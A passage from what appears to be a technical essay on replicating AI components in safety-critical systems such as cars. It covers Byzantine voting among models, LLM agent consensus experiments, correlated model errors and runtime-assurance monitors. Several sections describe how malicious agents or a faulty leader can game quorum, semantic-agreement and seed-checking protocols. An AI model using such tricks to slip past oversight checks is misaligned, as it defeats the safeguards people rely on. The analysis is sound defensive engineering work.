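| Healthy replicas always form a quorum | Restored, if they finish on time | Still lost |
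| Healthy replicas never propose conflicting plans | Restored | Still lost |
| Memories stay identical | Restored, if they start identical and process inputs in the same order | Still lost |
| Investigators can replay an incident | Restored | Restored, if the log contains each replica's own inputs |

The right-hand column follows from the consistent comparison problem. A network that can tell a person from a plastic bag must change its output somewhere between the two, and images from two cameras can fall on opposite sides of that boundary even if the arithmetic is perfect.

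Replicas can exchange their camera images and all work from the same set, as the brake computers do with pedal readings. But a pedal reading takes a few bytes and an image may take millions, so exchanging images needs a much faster network.

### Byzantine fault tolerance for AI modules

Some researchers hope to make AI safer with the methods of replicated flight computers. In *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, deVadoss and Artzt (2025) propose running several AI models on every critical decision and acting only on an output that a quorum supports. Tolerating *f* faulty models takes 3*f* + 1 in total. The models may be copies of one another, but deVadoss and Artzt recommend different designs and training data. They describe an architecture and possible uses but report no experiment.

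The modules would work in lock-step, each processing one frame of input and waiting until the group has agreed on an output before starting the next. The paper mentions faster arrangements in which modules run ahead of the vote, but says that in safety-critical settings "deterministic execution and synchronization are usually preferred" because they make the system's state clear at each decision point. The same reasoning led to the Shuttle's synchronised computers. However, the paper describes language models as inherently stochastic and doesn't explain how to make the modules deterministic, so modules in lock-step would decide about the same frame but might still reach different decisions.

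To make the outputs comparable, deVadoss and Artzt suggest reducing them to a *common decision space*, such as a short list of commands. If the only choices are "brake", "continue", "swerve left" and "swerve right", differences in wording disappear and the voter can't average left with right. Healthy modules can still disagree when "brake" and "continue" have almost the same score.

For the agreement itself, they recommend Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance (PBFT), a protocol that Castro and Liskov (1999) designed for ordinary replicated services. With four modules, the adapted version works as follows:

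1. One module, the leader, sends its proposed output to the others.
2. Every module tells the others which proposal it has received. Once a module has evidence that three modules hold the same proposal, it knows that no conflicting proposal can gain the same support.
3. It then announces that it is ready to commit, and acts when three modules have announced the same.

If the leader fails to win agreement, the group replaces it and tries again.

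These messages establish that the modules hold the same proposal, not that the proposal is right. That is enough for a conventional service, which only needs its replicas to process requests in the same order, but it is not enough for deciding whether a car should continue driving. If the other modules accept whatever the leader proposes, a faulty leader controls the car. If they accept only a proposal identical to their own answer, healthy modules may fail to form a quorum, and the protocol will replace a healthy leader. Any rule between these extremes must specify how far a proposal may differ from a module's own answer.

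*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) describes a valid leader proposing a correctly written command that deletes the only usable backup of some data. PBFT can replicate that deletion perfectly, so the paper proposes a separate vote, before execution, on whether a command is safe.

Timing is another difficulty. According to the journal version of *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, the protocol prevents conflicting decisions however long messages are delayed, but it can reach a decision only if they arrive reasonably promptly. deVadoss and Artzt suggest replacing the leader if the modules miss a deadline, but the car still needs a command at that deadline.

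The paper is also unclear about the size of the quorum. For five modules with one faulty, it first requires four to agree, then allows the car to act after "3 (or 4)" have signed off. Three are too few because two groups of three out of five may share only one member. If that member is faulty, it can support "brake" in one group and "continue" in the other. Two groups of four share at least three members, so at least two healthy modules would have to support both actions for both to pass.

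deVadoss and Artzt would have a supervisor flag or restart any module that departs from the consensus too often. For nondeterministic modules, "too often" is a statistical question. Suppose a healthy module departs from the majority in 1 per cent of decisions and a damaged one in 2 per cent. If the departures are independent, the supervisor needs roughly 5,000 decisions, or more than eight minutes at ten a second, to tell the two apart reliably. That may be acceptable while healthy modules outvote the damaged one, since Butler found that replicated systems can often take a few minutes over a diagnosis. An exact comparison, though, would reveal the damage at the first wrong bit.

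### Four votes for a plastic bag

In the paper's main example, five modules in a self-driving car examine an object on the road. Four classify it as a harmless plastic bag and vote to continue, but the fifth classifies it as a person and votes to brake. The car follows the majority and continues.

The example works because deVadoss and Artzt stipulate that the fifth module is wrong. A real voter receives only the votes, and those five votes would be the same if the object were a person whom four modules had missed.

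How likely that is depends on whether the modules err independently. Suppose one such object in 100 is a person and each module is wrong 5 per cent of the time. If errors are independent, four modules would almost never miss the same person, and the chance that this object is a person is about one in 680,000. Suppose instead that the four modules share a camera that makes them all wrong together 5 per cent of the time, while the fifth uses radar. These votes are then equally likely whether the object is a person (the four are wrong and the radar module is right) or a bag (the four are right and the radar module is wrong), so the chance that it is a person remains one in 100.

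If hitting a person is 1,000 times as bad as braking for a bag, the car should brake whenever the chance that the object is a person is above about one in 1,000. It should therefore continue in the first case and brake in the second. A fixed majority rule can't do both, because the votes are identical in the two cases.

deVadoss and Artzt recognise part of this problem. They note that a strict majority can miss a hazard that only one specialised module detects, and suggest that the voter might give radar more weight in fog. They also warn that modules with a shared flaw can agree on a bad decision. Letting any single module trigger the brakes would protect the person in the example, but if each of the five sees an imaginary person once in 10,000 decisions, the car would brake needlessly up to 18 times an hour.

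The Shuttle's voting scheme didn't need to account for such probabilities, because if one of its four identical computers disagreed with the other three, it had almost certainly failed. But in the car, a module that disagrees with the others may be the only one that is right.

### Can language models reach agreement by themselves?

Ordinary software could handle the exchange of votes. In several recent experiments, language models were instead asked to negotiate an agreement by sending one another messages.

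In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave each agent a random number from 0 to 50. The agents had up to 50 rounds to agree on one of the starting numbers, and none had a reason to prefer one number over another. In each round, every agent sent all the others a proposal and a justification, then voted on whether to stop. Only 41.6 per cent of the 600 runs with no faulty agents ended in valid agreement. The success rate was 67.4 per cent for a 14-billion-parameter model and 15.8 per cent for an 8-billion-parameter one. The success rate fell from 46.6 per cent with four agents to 33.3 per cent with sixteen.

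Most failed groups ran out of time, and few settled on a wrong value. Even when no agents were malicious, a warning that some might be lowered the larger model's success rate from 75.4 to 59.1 per cent. A conventional program can solve the fault-free task in one round, for instance by having every agent adopt the smallest number.

In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) tested 15 honest agents on a similar task, using a 3-billion-parameter model. In theory, a suitable algorithm could guarantee agreement with up to seven malicious agents added. At a temperature of 0.5, the honest agents agreed in 7 of 10 runs with no malicious agents, but in only 1 of 10 with two. Allowing more rounds did not reliably help.

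The researchers then added a conventional filter. If there were two malicious agents, for example, it removed the two highest and two lowest numbers before passing the rest to the model, much like the clock correction described earlier. With the filter, the agents agreed in 10 of 10 runs with either two or four malicious agents. Setting it to remove six numbers from each end also worked when there were fewer malicious agents, or none. These are small samples, and the malicious agents proposed extreme numbers, which are what the filter removes. An attacker who proposed numbers within the honest agents' range might get past it.

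More capable models can do much better. In *AgentsNet*, Grötschla, Müller and colleagues (2025) asked networks of 4 to 16 agents to agree on 0 or 1, with each agent able to message only its neighbours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded every time, and Llama 4 Scout 67 per cent of the time. Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded 85 per cent of the time in these small networks but almost never with 100 agents. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024) found a similar divide in simulations with 50 agents, where some models always reached full agreement and others never did.

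Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann (2026), in *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives*, made the task harder by giving the agents conflicting interests. Thirty-six agents had 50 rounds to agree on red or blue. Each earned £0.20 if the group chose its preferred colour, £0.15 if the group chose the other, and nothing if the group failed to agree. Six open models agreed in 165 of 2,160 games, or 7.6 per cent, and ChatGPT 5.6-sol agreed in 129 of 180, or 71 per cent. The gap is wider in the six settings that all the models played, where the open models agreed in only 2 of 1,080 games.

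The shape of the network also mattered. Agents running ChatGPT 5.6-sol agreed in 111 of 120 games on two kinds of network, but in only 18 of 60 when they formed nine tight groups of four with few links between them. Without messages, they never agreed on that network. An agent whose whole group had chosen red saw a red majority and had little reason to change, even if most of the other groups were blue. *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance*, a 2026 paper, reports that its agents agreed consistently only when every agent could communicate with every other. They then needed three rounds, however many agents there were.

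Replicas in a car would have no conflicting interests and could all communicate directly, so these experiments don't predict how often they would agree. The experiments do give designers a reason not to have the models run the agreement protocol themselves. At ten decisions a second, a group that agreed 99 per cent of the time would fail to agree 360 times an hour, and every round of negotiation would require another run of the model.

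Simple rules imposed from outside also help agents that share work. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026), teams that divided up a programming job among themselves overwrote one another's files and started functions before the code those functions depended on was ready. These teams had a median of 19 failed tests, compared with 4 for teams whose tasks were assigned in advance.

### Voting on meaning

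A common decision space works for driving commands, but not for an explanation, a program or a long plan. Healthy models can express the same answer in many ways, so the voter has to compare what the outputs mean. deVadoss and Artzt suggest checking three assistants' answers for consistency before showing one to the user, but they don't define consistency.

Computer programs are a favourable case for voting because the voter can run them and compare their results. The method in *Majority Voting for Code Generation* (2026) runs every candidate program on the same test inputs and selects the one whose results agree most, on average, with those of the others. Grouping programs only when their results match on every input is brittle, because one unusual input can separate otherwise equivalent programs. Someone still has to choose the inputs, and two programs that match on all of them may differ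 on others.

Prose has no such test. Xu, Ounis and colleagues (2026), in *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, built a protocol for agents that give a verdict on a claim, such as "supported" or "insufficient evidence", and explain why. A neural network called an encoder turns each answer into a list of numbers representing a direction in space, so that answers with similar meanings should point in similar directions. The protocol certifies a shared meaning if at least 2*f* + 1 answers with the same verdict point within about 37 degrees of one of them.

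Honest answers were too scattered for this to work. One in ten lay more than 57 degrees from the centre of the honest group. Xu and colleagues also wrote attacks that kept the majority's verdict but corrupted the reasoning, and these typically lay only 33 to 49 degrees away. Any limit wide enough to accept the honest answers would therefore also accept most of the attacks. With the limit set to reject 5 per cent of honest answers, the encoder caught at most 8 per cent of the attacks. A simple comparison of wording caught 38 to 80 per cent.

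The scatter came largely from the loose answer format. When Xu and colleagues required more tightly structured answers, the scatter shrank by a factor of twenty and the attacks stood out. Designers may therefore gain more by restricting what the models can output than by improving the encoder.

The encoder also brings back the problem the vote was meant to solve. All healthy voters have to sign an identical summary of the agreed meaning, so the encoder must give each of them the same result. Comparing wording meets this condition because it is exactly deterministic.

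While checking their own protocol, Xu and colleagues found that two attackers could change the outcome of a vote. If five of eight honest agents choose "insufficient evidence" and three choose "supported", the attackers can vote "supported" to tie the vote at five each. The protocol's published tie-break rule then favours "supported", and five votes are enough for a certificate, so the protocol certifies the honest minority's answer. The researchers fixed this by requiring a lead of at least one vote, which reduced the share of decided rounds by no more than 2 percentage points.

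In the tests, the semantic vote and a vote on the verdicts alone reached decisions on exactly the same tasks. Xu and colleagues claim no safety advantage for the semantic vote. Its main benefit is a record of the reasoning behind a decision, which an auditor can check later.

A voter that compares meanings has to determine which differences matter. "Slow down" and "stop" may be equivalent 200 metres from a crossing but not 10 metres from it. Unlike a voter that compares bits, this one can make mistakes about road situations, so engineers have to test its decisions as well as the models'.

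Agreement on meaning can also be agreement on a mistake. He and Yu (2026), in *The Honest Quorum Problem*, describe groups in which every member follows the protocol and signs correctly, yet the group approves an invalid action. They use two quantities to describe the risk. Let *e* be the largest number of non-Byzantine replicas likely to approve the same invalid action. Let *u* be the largest number likely to provide no usable support for a valid action, because they reject it, answer differently or run out of time. With *N* replicas, of which *f* are Byzantine, an invalid action can collect up to *f* + *e* votes, while a valid one can count on only *N* − *f* − *u*. The number of votes required, *q*, must therefore satisfy

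*f* + *e* < *q* ≤ *N* − *f* − *u*.

PBFT with four replicas has *f* = 1 and *q* = 3, which leaves *u* = 0. If one replica is silent, a single unusual answer from a healthy replica blocks the decision, which is why the quorum in the earlier example formed only 73 per cent of the time. Ten replicas with *q* = 7 and one Byzantine fault can tolerate two unusable answers and up to five matching mistakes. Engineers have to estimate *e* and *u* from tests because the protocol doesn't determine them, and *e* depends on how often the models make the same mistake.

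### Voting for a better answer

Variation between copies can also be useful. If a model answers correctly 90 per cent of the time, three identical copies with identical inputs are all right or all wrong together, so a vote still gives 90 per cent. Three independent samples have a correct majority with a probability of

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 97.2 per cent.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) takes this much further. For each step of a long task, its system keeps drawing answers until one is ahead of the others by *k* votes. If there are two possible answers and each sample is independently correct with probability *p*, the wrong one wins with a probability of

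1 / (1 + (*p* / (1 − *p*))^*k*).

With *p* = 0.99 and *k* = 3, the chance of an error at each step is about one in a million, so a task of a million steps has a 36 per cent chance of finishing without an error. Raising *k* to 4 increases that chance to 99 per cent. The required lead grows only logarithmically with the number of steps. The method depends on the errors being independent and on the correct answer being the most likely one at every step. If the model usually gets a step wrong, more votes make the wrong answer more likely to win.

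Some papers describe this kind of voting in terms of fault tolerance. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) treats a model's errors as crash faults and concludes that 2*f* + 1 agents are enough instead of 3*f* + 1. But a crash fault means that a computer stops responding, so the term does not fit a model that returns a wrong answer. Even so, 2*f* + 1 agents are enough if they all receive the same input, all the non-faulty ones give the same correct answer, and a reliable voter counts the results. The *f* + 1 correct agents then outvote the *f* faulty ones, even if those are Byzantine.

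Castro and Liskov conclude in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, as quoted in a 2015 blog post about the paper, that their protocol can't mask a software error that occurs at every replica, but can mask errors that occur independently, including nondeterministic ones. This works when healthy replicas share one correct result and an occasional error affects a few of them, but it doesn't help when healthy replicas produce different acceptable results.

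Voting to detect faults thus requires copies that match, whereas voting to improve accuracy requires samples that vary. When samples vary, some will be outvoted even on healthy hardware. A lost vote is then weak evidence of a hardware fault, and a system that removed a processor after each one would soon run out of healthy processors.

A system can use bitwise comparison to detect hardware faults and still vote among different samples if it keeps the two comparisons separate. Suppose three samples use different random seeds, and two processors compute each sample reproducibly from the same input. If the two results for one seed differ in any bit, one of those processors is faulty and the system discards that sample. The system then chooses the answer by majority vote among the remaining samples. This requires six runs of the model instead of three, and the bitwise check detects hardware faults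 but not mistakes in the model.

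## Do different models protect better than identical copies?

If identical copies of a network use reproducible arithmetic and receive the same inputs, a voter can compare their outputs bit for bit and detect hardware faults immediately. But the copies share every mistake the network has learned. If one copy mistakes a person in a dark coat for a shadow, the others do too, and the voter finds no disagreement.

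Different models may not share that mistake, so deVadoss and Artzt recommend mixing designs, for instance a neural network with a decision tree. But a voter can't require exact agreement between different models, because the consistent comparison problem can make them disagree even on the same inputs. If three models look for a person ahead and each errs independently in 5 per cent of cases, they will disagree in about 14 per cent of cases, even on healthy hardware.

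As with samples that use different seeds, a designer can run each model on two processors to keep the bitwise check for hardware faults. The extra processors are worthwhile only if the models make different mistakes.

### How much a vote can gain

In a yes-or-no decision, two wrong models always give the same wrong answer, so a vote of three fails whenever at least two of them err. If each errs independently in 5 per cent of cases, the majority is wrong with a probability of

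3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725, or about 0.7 per cent.

Now suppose that all three models err together in 2 per cent of cases, perhaps because none of their training sets included people in wheelchairs. Each model still errs in 5 per cent of cases overall, so its error rate *q* in the remaining 98 per cent must satisfy 0.02 + 0.98*q* = 0.05, which gives *q* = 3.06 per cent. If those remaining errors are independent, the majority is wrong with a probability of

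0.02 + 0.98 × (3*q*²(1 − *q*) + *q*³) = 0.0227, or about 2.3 per cent.

The vote now removes just over half of the errors instead of six in seven. Adding models barely helps:

| Number of models | Majority error if independent | Majority error if all err together in 2% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 2.0% |

Models can also err together without sharing a flaw, because some cases are harder than others. Suppose each model errs in 1 per cent of easy cases and 41 per cent of hard ones, and one case in ten is hard. Its overall error rate is again 5 per cent. Even if the models err independently within each group, the majority is wrong in 37 per cent of hard cases and 3.7 per cent of all cases.

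Eckhardt and Lee worked out this effect for conventional programs in the 1980s. *The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity* (2014) describes how Littlewood and Miller extended the theory to programs developed by different methods. Using different methods can help if the resulting programs tend to fail on different cases. For example, fog that obscures a camera's view may hardly affect radar, so a camera and a radar may fail together less often than two cameras.

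*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that correlated errors put a lower limit on the majority's error rate. In its mathematical model, each language model has a hidden score for every question and errs when the score is too low. Any two models' scores have a correlation of ρ. If each model is right with probability α, the majority's error rate approaches

Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √ρ)

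as the number of models grows, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With α = 0.95 and ρ = 0.5, the limit is 1 per cent. It falls to zero only if ρ does.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Supporters of N-version programming expected programmers who worked separately to make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested this in an experiment they published in 1986. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification without discussing it with one another. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a possible missile.

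Knight and Leveson admitted a program to the experiment once it had passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs. A program failed a test if any of its 241 results differed from those of a well-tested reference program.

In an earlier experiment with the same task, versions had appeared to fail because they did equivalent calculations in different orders. Knight and Leveson therefore gave every programmer the same function for comparing numbers to limited precision. This reduced false disagreements but also removed one source of diversity.

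The 27 programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 passed more than 99.9 per cent of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, and on two of these tests eight programs failed. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, they would have failed together on only about 126 tests. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, so chance can't explain it.

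The programs contained 45 faults, and about half of these involved two or more programs. For example, each program had to determine whether three points lay on a straight line. One method is to measure the angle at one of the points, which is 180 degrees if that point is between the others and 0 degrees if it is at one end. More than one programmer forgot one of these two cases. As a result, one program failed 231 tests and another failed 37, all of them among the 231.

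Voting still made failures roughly 17 times rarer. A single program failed 0.07 per cent of the tests on average, while a group of three failed about 0.004 per cent. But if the failures had been independent, a group of three would have failed only about one test in a million, more than 600 times less often than a single program.

### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming at UCLA, and three of his former students argued that the students in the experiment had used too casual a programming process, that the testing was inadequate and that the task was too small. They also said their own experiments had given different results.

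Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that their programs had failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. The 200 tests were only an entry check, run after the programmers had done their own testing. The UCLA experiments had also used students, and the programs in the main UCLA study were small too.

That study found only one pair of identical faults among the 82 its programmers removed before the programs were accepted. Knight and Leveson replied that a voter compares results, not faults. In their own experiment, programs with seemingly unrelated faults had failed on the same inputs. The UCLA researchers had not tested whether their programs failed independently.

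The two sides also disagreed about how much to specify. UCLA's specification was 64 pages long and fixed the algorithms and several intermediate results, so that the system could compare the versions at many points and repair a failed one from the others' state. Closer comparison leaves less room for the versions to differ, and Knight and Leveson argued that UCLA's specification made the designs practically identical.

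This is one side's account of the dispute, but a separate experiment supports its central claim. NASA and four universities produced 20 programs for *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, and Knight and Leveson report that these did not fail independently either. Groups of three failed 0.02 per cent of the time, compared with 0.6 per cent for single programs. None of these experiments shows how professional teams with a stricter process would perform. Knight and Leveson objected to reliability calculations that assume independence, but they did not claim that N-version programming is useless.

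### The same task for coding agents

AI coding agents have made it easy to produce many versions of a program. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to five agent systems running 23 models and had them write programs in three languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the entry tests. Two or more of these programs failed on the same input for 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently.

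The most common mistake was in finding the smallest circle that contains three points. Many programs calculated the circle through all three, which can be much larger. For points at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 0.5), the smallest containing circle has a radius of 2, but the circle through all three has a radius of 4.25. The mistake appeared in programs written by different agents and in different languages.

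Voting among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of this gain came from outvoting one bad program, which failed 10,469 times. The other 47 programs averaged about 173 failures each. About a third of the groups of three still failed on some inputs, because they contained programs with the same fault.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) used a broader set of 224 problems and 12 models. Voting among five programs raised the average share of fully correct solutions from 88 to 91 per cent, which was 44 per cent of the gain that independent failures would have produced. When all the programs came from the same model, voting achieved less than 30 per cent of the possible gain.

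### Detectors that miss the same objects

*N-version machine learning* applies the idea to learned components. The versions can be different models that receive the same input, or copies of one model that receive different inputs. In earlier work on image classifiers, Fumio Machida described such groups by their *coverage*, the share of cases that at least one version gets right, and their *certainty*, the share that all versions get right. No voting rule's accuracy can exceed the coverage, because voting can't recover an answer that no version gives.

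Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, adapted these measures to systems that find objects on the road. They recorded 2,000 images from each of five cameras on a car in a driving simulator. The measures count each object separately and include false detections:

| System | Coverage | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| One detector, one camera | 80.6% | 80.6% |
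| One detector, five cameras | 90.3% | 68.7% |
| Five different detectors, one camera | 95.6% | 62.8% |

Different detectors increased coverage more than different cameras did, although the cameras were at most 1.2 metres apart and so had similar views. All five detectors were wrong about the same 4.4 per cent of objects. For 37.2 per cent of objects, at least one detector was wrong, so no detector's error rate can be higher than that. If all five had that error rate and their errors were independent, they would all be wrong about only 0.7 per cent of objects.

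The design of the detectors mattered too. Two detectors from the YOLO family were both wrong on 15.6 per cent of objects, compared with 7.1 per cent for the best pair with different designs.

High coverage doesn't guarantee an accurate result, because voting can't determine which detector is right. Nagao and Machida scored the combined output on a standard scale from 0 to 1. The best single detector scored 0.588, and four detectors together scored 0.609 when the system accepted any object that at least two of them found. Adding the weakest detector as a fifth reduced the score to 0.559, below the best single detector's, but it also raised the required number of matching detections from two to three.

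*Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) proposes giving more weight to models that are more reliable or more confident. This can stop weak models from outvoting a strong one, but it can't correct a mistake that all of them make.

### Language models with the same wrong answers

Accurate models agree whenever both are right, so their overall rate of agreement is a poor measure of whether they share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures agreement only on multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On one set of questions, pairs drawn from 71 models gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another set, pairs drawn from 349 models did so 42 per cent of the time, compared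 with 13 per cent by chance.

Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related.

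Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity with a metric called CAPA:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often two independent models would give the same answer if they had the same accuracies as the pair being compared. Suppose two models each answer 90 per cent of four-option questions correctly. By chance, both would be right on 81 per cent of questions and choose the same wrong answer on 0.1 × 0.1 × ⅓, or about 0.3 per cent, so chance agreement is 81.3 per cent. If they actually agree on 88 per cent, CAPA is (0.88 − 0.813) / (1 − 0.813), or about 0.36. Independent models would score 0, and models that always agree would score 1. The full metric also uses the probabilities that the models assign to each option. Goel and colleagues found that more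 capable models made more similar mistakes.

Some of this similarity may come from errors in the answer keys. If a key is wrong, models that give the correct answer will appear to share a mistake. But errors are also correlated in forecasting, where actual events determine the correct answers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The correlation between human forecasters' errors is usually 0.1 to 0.3.

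Even pairwise correlations can understate how often a whole group of models fails together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 15 leading models and found that all of them were wrong on the same 16 of 480 questions, or 3.3 per cent. A standard statistical model based on the pairwise correlations predicted only 0.11 per cent. Sixteen is a small count, but even the lower end of the 95 per cent confidence interval, 1.9 per cent, is far above the prediction.

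Voting among models that make the same errors gains little and can make the result worse. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. *Hidden Clones* (2026) tested 17 models that answer questions about images, five of them from one family. On some questions, that family's shared wrong answer outvoted the best model's correct one.

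| Test | Best single model | Vote | At least one model right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colombian law, 15 models | 90.5% | 84.3% | 98.4% |
| Questions about images, 17 models | 86.3% | 86.7% | 95.1% |

Repeated answers from one model usually add even less. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had small models estimate unknown quantities many times. For a typical model, averaging 30 estimates helped only as much as averaging 1.1 to 1.3 independent ones would, because all 30 shared the model's error on that question.

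### What a designer would have to show

To check whether models fail independently, the designer has to run them all on the same cases and count how often they fail together. Buying them from three companies is not enough evidence of independence, as the Google and Writer models show. If one model fails *F*₁ of *T* tests and another fails *F*₂, independent models would on average share *F*₁ × *F*₂ / *T* failures. In 1,000 tests, two independent models that each fail 50 should share about 2.5 failures, so two that share 20 are not independent.

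The test cases have to resemble real use, with fog, darkness and unusual objects as common as they are on the road. The designer should also test difficult conditions separately, because a low average failure rate can hide a condition in which all the models fail. Nogueira and colleagues analysed ordinary tests and edge cases separately for a similar reason.

The correct answers used to test the models must come from a source that doesn't share their mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that when one language model graded others, it overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. A designer looking for shared errors would miss them if she labelled road images with a model similar to those being tested.

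The designer also has to count the tests in which all the models fail, since correlations between pairs can underestimate how often this happens. If *n* representative and independent tests produce no shared failure, she can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. After 200 such tests, the rate could still be 1.5 per cent, nearly as high as in the earlier example. After 3,000, it is probably below 0.1 per cent. Consecutive video frames don't count as separate tests because they show nearly the same scene. She must repeat the tests whenever someone retrains or replaces a model.

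If the designer only needs the vote to be right 99 per cent of the time, she can measure its error rate directly and doesn't have to assume independence. She can't do this for a requirement of one failure in a billion hours, because it would take about three billion hours of testing without a failure, or some 340,000 years for one car. Testing each model separately and multiplying the failure rates would be much quicker, but this is valid only if the models fail independently. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments can't establish independence at such low failure rates. She would have to observe how often the models fail together, which takes as long as testing the whole system.

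## Where can a learned component sit in a replicated safety-critical system?

Tests can't show that a vote among different models fails less than once in a billion hours, so a designer who uses a model in a critical system has to limit how much depends on it. She can run one model and give its output to all the replicas as an input, have a conventional program check its output, or run identical copies on separate chips and compare their results. The last option protects against a faulty chip but not against errors in the model.

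### One output for every replica

Replicas can use random numbers if they all receive the same ones, and a designer can treat a neural network's output the same way. *Non-determinism in Byzantine Fault-Tolerant Replication* (Cachin, Schubert and Vukolić, 2016) describes this method for services that must survive Byzantine faults. One replica, the leader, runs the nondeterministic program and records every choice that could have gone differently. The other replicas check this record and then adopt the leader's result.

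In a car with four computers, one cycle might go as follows:

1. The computers agree on the camera images and other inputs.
2. The leader runs the model and sends its output, for example "brake at 30 per cent", with the random seed it used.
3. The other computers exchange what they received, so that a faulty leader can't give them different commands.
4. Each computer checks the leader's record.
5. All four store the output as an input and run the rest of the program from it.

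The output originates inside one computer, so the exchange needs either four participants or signed messages, as a pedal reading from computer A did.

The model can now be nondeterministic without making the replicas' states diverge. The rest of the program still produces identical outputs, so the voter can compare them bit for bit. A restarted computer can copy the common state, and investigators can replay an incident from the log without running the model again.

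The weak point is the check in step 4, which doesn't establish that the leader's result is safe. Cachin and colleagues define it as a function that returns "true" only if the program could have produced that result from the same state and request. If a healthy model sometimes mistakes a person for a plastic bag, "continue" is a possible output for that image. The other computers can then confirm that the leader ran the model correctly and adopt a command that causes a collision with the person.

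Leaving out the check would be worse. A fault in the leader's processor could then reach the brakes however many computers adopted its output.

The simplest check is to rerun the model with the recorded seed, but two healthy computers get the same answer only if the arithmetic is reproducible. Otherwise the check needs a tolerance. For example, if the leader's model writes a plan in words by always choosing the highest-scoring token, another computer can run the model over the finished text and compare each recorded token's score with its own top score at that position. If the top score is 12.00, rounding may explain a recorded token that scores 11.98, but a score of 8.00 means the leader is faulty.

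With a tolerance of 0.1, a faulty leader can still choose freely between two tokens, which might be "left" and "right", wherever their scores are within 0.1 of each other. Cooper and colleagues found scores this close for about 1 per cent of tokens, or about ten places in a plan of 1,000 tokens.

A faulty leader can also exploit deliberate randomness. If the model brakes needlessly in one run out of 10,000, a leader that picks its own seed can try thousands of seeds and record one that causes the mistake. Because the record is genuine, the other computers accept it. Cachin and colleagues' Mastercrypt protocol prevents this by requiring the leader to use a *verifiable random function*, which gives exactly one number for each operation and a proof that the number is correct. They designed it for services that must keep their random numbers unpredictable to outsiders. A car doesn't need this,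 so its computers can derive each seed from the cycle number.

### Running the model everywhere first

Cachin and colleagues also offer Sieve, a protocol for programs that cannot be modified to record their choices. With four replicas, it tolerates one Byzantine fault. All four run the operation provisionally and send the leader signed checksums of their results. The leader waits for three checksums and confirms the operation if two of them match. Every replica then adopts the matching result, even if it had calculated a different one. If no two checksums match, the replicas cancel the operation and restore their earlier state.

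Two matching checksums guarantee that at least one healthy replica calculated the result, but not that most healthy replicas did. If one healthy model outputs "brake" and another outputs "swerve", a faulty model can determine the outcome by copying either.

Sieve suits programs that are almost always deterministic, and Cachin and colleagues state that it would not work for probabilistic functions. Long language-model outputs would cause the same problem even without deliberate randomness. In the earlier calculation for different types of GPU, two copies produced the same 1,000 tokens only about 4 per cent of the time. The chance that any two of three copies match is therefore at most 12 per cent, so Sieve would cancel most of the plans.

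Developers built Sieve into Hyperledger Fabric, software for shared ledgers among known organisations. By November 2016 the project had decided to replace it with a design in which one replica makes the nondeterministic choices for the others. Cachin and colleagues still argue for using Sieve when a program's code is difficult to change.

These protocols assume a partially synchronous network. A ledger can cancel an operation or wait while its replicas choose a new leader, but a moving car needs a command in every cycle. If the model produces no acceptable output, the car's computers must also agree on that by a fixed time and have a fallback command to use.

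### A simpler program with the last word

The *Simplex architecture* provides that alternative. The survey *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a primary controller, which may be a neural network or even a human pilot, that normally controls the vehicle. When a monitor detects an imminent breach of a safety limit, a switch transfers control to a verified backup controller. In Auto GCAS, which keeps fighter aircraft from flying into the ground, the backup is a fixed manoeuvre in which the aircraft rolls and pulls up.

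This is the best-known form of runtime assurance, in which a trusted monitor limits what a complex component can do. ASTM F3269, an aviation standard practice, sets out the approach for aircraft functions too complex to verify by the usual methods.

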